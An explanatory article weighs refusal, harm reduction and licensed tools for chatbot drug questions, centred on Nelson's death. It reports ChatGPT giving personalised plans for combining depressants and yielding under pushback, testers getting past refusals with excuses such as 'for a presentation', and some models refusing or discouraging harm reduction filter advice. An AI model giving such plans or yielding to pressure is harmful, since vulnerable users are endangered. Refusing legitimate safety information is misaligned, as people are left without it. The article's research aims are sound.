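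None of these approaches would have allowed ChatGPT to suggest an amount of Xanax, so they differ less about Nelson's last night than it may seem. The harder case is his question of November 2023, when he wanted a strong high from kratom without overdosing.

### Refusing and referring people to care

The main argument for refusing is that a chatbot can't examine anyone. Craig Smollin, a toxicologist and a medical director at the California Poison Control System, reviewed Nelson's chats for SFGATE. In Lassen News' *California Poison Control System warns*, he says that AI assistants can explain what a substance is but "can't safely evaluate an exposure". The risk depends on the person's age and weight, the dose, the timing and the exact product. ChatGPT had only what Nelson typed and what it had stored about him, and on his last night that may not have included the alcohol or the exact product.

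Users can also bargain over partial answers, as Nelson did when he reworded his question about Xanax and cannabis. A flat rule is easier to check too, because a reviewer can see whether the model suggested an amount without judging whether the amount was safe.

A chatbot can also usefully refer people to Poison Control. Pharmacists, nurses and other specialists answer its free, confidential hotline, 1-800-222-1222, all night. They often help callers manage at home, which might reassure a student who fears that a call will bring an ambulance. Smollin helps run the service, so he would naturally recommend it, but if Nelson was still alert and breathing normally at 12:21 a.m., it was probably the best place to take his question; otherwise, he needed 911.

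The refusal Nelson got in 2023 was much less helpful. It only pointed him to a health care professional, and he left without learning anything about kratom.

This exchange is weak evidence that refusals fail, though it is often used to show that they do. Nobody has reported what Nelson did next. He may have guessed at an amount, found one on a forum or dropped the idea for the night. The advice his parents blame for his death came after ChatGPT had stopped refusing.

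Their demand that ChatGPT automatically end conversations involving illicit drug use, reported by Daily Journal, is harder to defend. If the topic alone had triggered a shutdown on 17 May 2025, Nelson's friend might never have seen ChatGPT's correct warning about the Xanax overdose. But a shutdown just after that warning would have prevented the ten hours of increasingly relaxed advice that followed. A better rule would be for ChatGPT to keep the emergency advice on the screen and refuse to discuss anything else about drugs.

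### Giving safety information without a plan

Harm reduction workers start from the fact that many people will take the drug whatever the chatbot does. Needle exchanges are the classic example of this approach, and research has generally found that they reduce infections without increasing drug use. *ChatGPT's Drug Advice Under Scrutiny After Teen's Overdose* quotes Rhana Hashemi, who founded the drug education group Know Drugs, as saying that when institutions don't offer credible information, "young people still go looking".

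On this view, ChatGPT missed a good opportunity in 2023, when Nelson asked how to avoid an overdose. Without giving an amount, it could have usefully told him that kratom products vary in strength, that alcohol and sedatives make them much more dangerous, and that someone who is breathing slowly or can't be woken needs an ambulance.

Nelson's later chats seem to count against this approach, because ChatGPT used the language of harm reduction to praise his idea of doubling his cough syrup. But harm reduction workers don't consider this harm reduction. Phoenix Mohawk Kellye, who founded Rebel Harm Reduction, told Virdi that it is a "misconception that harm reduction workers can safely give people dosing advice". Joshua White, who founded a support line for people using psychedelics, said that validation can help but is sometimes dangerous, and that a person has a sense of when it is appropriate.

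ChatGPT should have insisted on discussing the dangers when Nelson asked about his blurred vision on 17 May, as Smollin told SFGATE he would have done. Instead, it told Nelson the blurring was normal as long as he didn't have certain other symptoms, such as flashing lights or full double vision. Those are eye symptoms, but the more urgent signs after taking two depressants are slow breathing and being hard to wake. The reply SFGATE quotes mentions neither, so Nelson could have had none of the symptoms ChatGPT listed and still been in danger.

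Under Smollin's rule, a clinician would not recommend another depressant to someone using kratom, but could still explain the danger to breathing, ask what else Nelson had taken and tell him where to get help. ChatGPT also warned Nelson on the last night, but it made the warning a condition in a plan for taking Xanax. Someone reading that may think the chatbot has already allowed for the danger.

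Harm reduction and dosing advice sometimes overlap, since harm reduction services commonly advise people to start with less than usual. The upper limit ChatGPT gave for Xanax in February 2025 could be read as similar caution, but it also served as permission to take up to that amount. A rule against suggesting any amount to someone who is combining depressants would settle most of these cases, including Nelson's last question. OpenAI's safe completion training should produce roughly that behaviour.

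A more serious problem is that harm reduction normally depends on people. Hashemi doesn't object to technology with strong guardrails, but she said that with chatbots "the human layer is missing". In Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?*, Lana Durjava of the International Network of People Who Use Drugs said that using AI responsibly for harm reduction requires some human supervision. A harm reduction worker who had talked to Nelson for 18 months would probably have noticed that he was getting worse. ChatGPT had stored a note about his drug problem and still helped him plan his drug use.

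### How chatbots have done in outside tests

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published the best-known test in August 2025, though it is now mostly of historical interest. The group's staff posed to ChatGPT as vulnerable teenagers and asked about drugs, eating disorders and self-harm, then repeated their questions on a larger scale. The group classified more than half of the 1,200 responses as dangerous.

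O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, reviewed more than three hours of the researchers' conversations with ChatGPT. They found that ChatGPT typically gave a warning and then a detailed, personalised plan, much as it did with Nelson. When it refused, the researchers could get the information by saying it was "for a presentation" or for a friend. Nearly half the time, ChatGPT also offered something they hadn't asked for, such as a playlist for a party with drugs. OpenAI replied that its work was ongoing but did not directly address the findings. It released GPT-5 the next day, so the study tested an older version of ChatGPT.

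In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) gave the same kinds of prompts to three later OpenAI models and to Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental health support. The table shows their results for substance use, with and without the excuse about a presentation.

| Model | Harmful answers | Harmful answers, with excuse | Offered a follow-up | Offered a follow-up, with excuse |
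|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 31% | 45% | 60% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 69% | 81% | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 43% | 92% | 69% |
| Ash | 9.9% | 8.8% | 3.6% | 12% |

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both did worse than GPT-5 on the plain prompts, so a newer model doesn't necessarily give safer answers about drugs. All three came out after OpenAI had adopted safe completion. However, four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, and the team tested these models through OpenAI's API, without the instructions OpenAI adds in ChatGPT. Their measure also rewards refusal, because a chatbot that refused every question would produce no harmful answers, even though it wouldn't help anyone.

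*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study, tested 18 chatbot configurations, also through APIs. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, an AI model played a user aged 13 to 17 for up to 20 exchanges, and another model graded the replies. The chatbots failed the criterion on dangerous substance use in 56% of the scenarios where it applied. That fell to 22% when the researchers added a prompt that gave the user's age range and asked for extra care. A chatbot failed a scenario if it failed in any version of it, so these aren't failure rates for ordinary replies.

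Mock and colleagues also tested the effect of a user rejecting a limit. They copied a conversation at the point where the chatbot set one, then had the simulated teenager accept it in one copy and push back in the other. Pushing back raised failures on substance use by 11.9 percentage points without the added prompt and by 4 points with it. Nelson often pushed back like this. The researchers could read the reasoning that nine of the models, none of them OpenAI's, wrote before replying. When that reasoning included a decision to skip or delay a safety step, the reason was almost always that the teenager had refused help.

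These results are fairly encouraging for OpenAI. Without the added prompt, its GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate of the 18 models, 14% across all topics. The prompt, which drew on OpenAI's principles for users under 18, cut failures on drug questions by more than half. OpenAI could try similar instructions for adults who mention combining depressants. The study included Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other recent models, but not GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released the same month.

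Refusals can cause harm that these two studies hardly measure. In *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, Choo, Smith and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots 12 questions about filters that remove bacteria and other impurities from drugs before injection, and scored the answers against guidance from harm reduction services. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87% and ChatGPT-4o 77%, while a version of DeepSeek R1 scored 22% and Llama 4 scored 18%. DeepSeek and Llama refused to explain how to use a filter. DeepSeek also discouraged people from using filters at all, which could lead to more infections among people who inject anyway.

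GPT-4o, the model in Nelson's case, also made mistakes, including bad advice about syringe size, but its answers were generally well informed. The researchers asked it clear questions from new accounts in July 2025, with no follow-ups. They therefore tested the model's knowledge, not its behavior after months of chats with one person.

None of these studies closely matches Nelson's last question, in which the missing fact was whether he had been drinking. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest. It tested eight models on 230 questions about two common painkillers. Two annotators labelled each proposed dose as allowed, not allowed or impossible to judge without more information.

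GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of Nelson's model, approved 48% of the doses that were not allowed and recognised only 4 of the 42 questions that needed more information. GPT-5.6 Terra, from 2026, approved 15% of those doses and recognised 33 of the 42 questions. That is a big improvement on the weakness that mattered most on Nelson's last night, but Terra still approved some doses it should have rejected, and the questions did not cover recreational drugs.

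Researchers could test current models on mixed drug use with *HRIPBench* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which contains 2,160 harm reduction questions with answers and evidence.

The biggest worry is still that chatbots become less safe in long conversations. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three openly available models against a simulated user who kept pressing for medical advice that should come from a professional. An automated classifier rated 85% to 100% of replies safe at the start, 38% to 46% by the sixth reply, and 15% to 28% by the fifty-first. The replies kept getting less safe even when the user's messages became milder, which suggests that the models were influenced by their own earlier concessions.

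That resembles Nelson's chat of 17 May, but it isn't good evidence about ChatGPT today. The models were fairly small, the user was more persistent than most people, and the medical results came from a single opening prompt. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) reports a similar problem in health conversations, where repeated suggestions from the user made a model less likely to keep its first answer.

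### Leaving drug questions to licensed tools

Eleveld told SFGATE that AI products for health should use only vetted information, require licences and decline questions they lack good information on. He sees "zero chance" that general chatbots can be safe for this, because their developers trained them on the whole internet, including a lot of false material.

White's concern about missing research supports the last of Eleveld's conditions. He told Virdi that the studies don't exist for many substances, so a chatbot can sound definitive without any evidence. A licence would also let someone other than the developer test a tool before the public uses it.

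But bad training data doesn't explain Nelson's last conversation very well. ChatGPT had the relevant fact about breathing and gave him a plan anyway, so vetting the information would not have been enough. Similarly, when Kousar and colleagues gave their models official drug facts, accuracy improved, but the models could become worse at noticing that a question lacked important information.

Drugbot, which the British charity Cranstoun developed with the company Substancy, is a more promising approach. According to Filter, it does not recommend medication or give detox guidance, and it directs users to human support if it detects signs of overdose risk. An early public version came out in December 2023, weeks after ChatGPT first refused to answer Nelson. If ChatGPT had sent him to something like it, he might have gotten some safety information and a way to reach a person.

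Other specialised tools have had mixed results:

- Ash did much better than OpenAI's models on the drug prompts, but in a study mostly by its own maker's staff. Their review of 20,000 real conversations with Ash covered suicide and self-harm, not drugs.
- Glow, an AI coach for people in recovery from substance use, mishandled 12 of 39 risky messages in *Initial Risk Probing and Feasibility Testing of Glow* (2026). When a user described smoking nearly all day to keep functioning, it replied, "That makes total sense."
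- Chatbots built for medical triage were the subject of *SIM-UT* (2026). In one example, a chatbot correctly advised emergency care, then withdrew the advice when the simulated user played down the symptom.
- Medically specialised models did especially badly over several turns in *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test. The median safety score for all models fell from about 9.5 to 5.5 by the third turn, and the specialised models fell below 4.

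ChatGPT Health also did badly on emergencies in the Mount Sinai study. A specialised label therefore means little without testing, and the testing has to include users who argue with the chatbot. A 2026 review, *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, reported that no known study had evaluated a language model as a dedicated harm reduction tool in addiction care.

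Even with a good specialised tool available, ChatGPT would still have to respond when its users asked about drugs. Nelson asked about them in the same chatbot he used for homework. In practice, Eleveld's proposal therefore means that a general chatbot would refuse such questions and refer people to a better source.

### What evidence would decide between them

No published study appears to have followed what people do after a chatbot refuses to answer their questions about drug use, and this is the most important gap in the evidence. They might call a hotline, ask a friend, search a forum, rephrase the question or take the drug without advice. The case for refusing or answering depends on how common each of these outcomes is.

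Knowing that some people ignore refusals, or that some follow good advice, isn't enough to tell whether a refusal or safety information would prevent more emergencies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask about a risky combination and 1% of those who go ahead have a medical emergency. If a refusal persuades 300 to stop, the other 700 will have about 7 emergencies. If safety information persuades only 100 to stop but reduces the risk for the other 900 by a third, they will have about 6, so the information is slightly better. If it reduces their risk by only a tenth, they will have about 8, and the refusal is better.

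OpenAI could study this without giving dangerous advice by randomly showing consenting adults either a refusal or safety information. Both responses would include the Poison Control number, and neither would suggest an amount to take. OpenAI could then count how many people call, how many rephrase the question, and how many say the next day that they took the drugs. Poison centres could also ask callers whether a chatbot had sent them. Emergency visits might be common enough to compare, though deaths would probably be too rare.

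The answer may also differ between users. A refusal could deter a curious 18-year-old who has never tried kratom but have no effect on someone who already takes it every day. Nelson may have gone from the first group to the second within 18 months. A study would need to separate these groups and follow people long enough to see whether occasional questions become a habit.

A useful test of Eleveld's proposal would have the same simulated adults press specialised tools and current general models over many conversations. If the specialised tools stay within their limits and the general models don't, he has a good case. If both exceed their limits, a licence based on single answers would offer false reassurance.

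OpenAI could publish how often people reword their question after ChatGPT refuses to discuss drugs, and how often the reworded question gets an answer. This would not require an experiment, because the company's logs should already contain the data.
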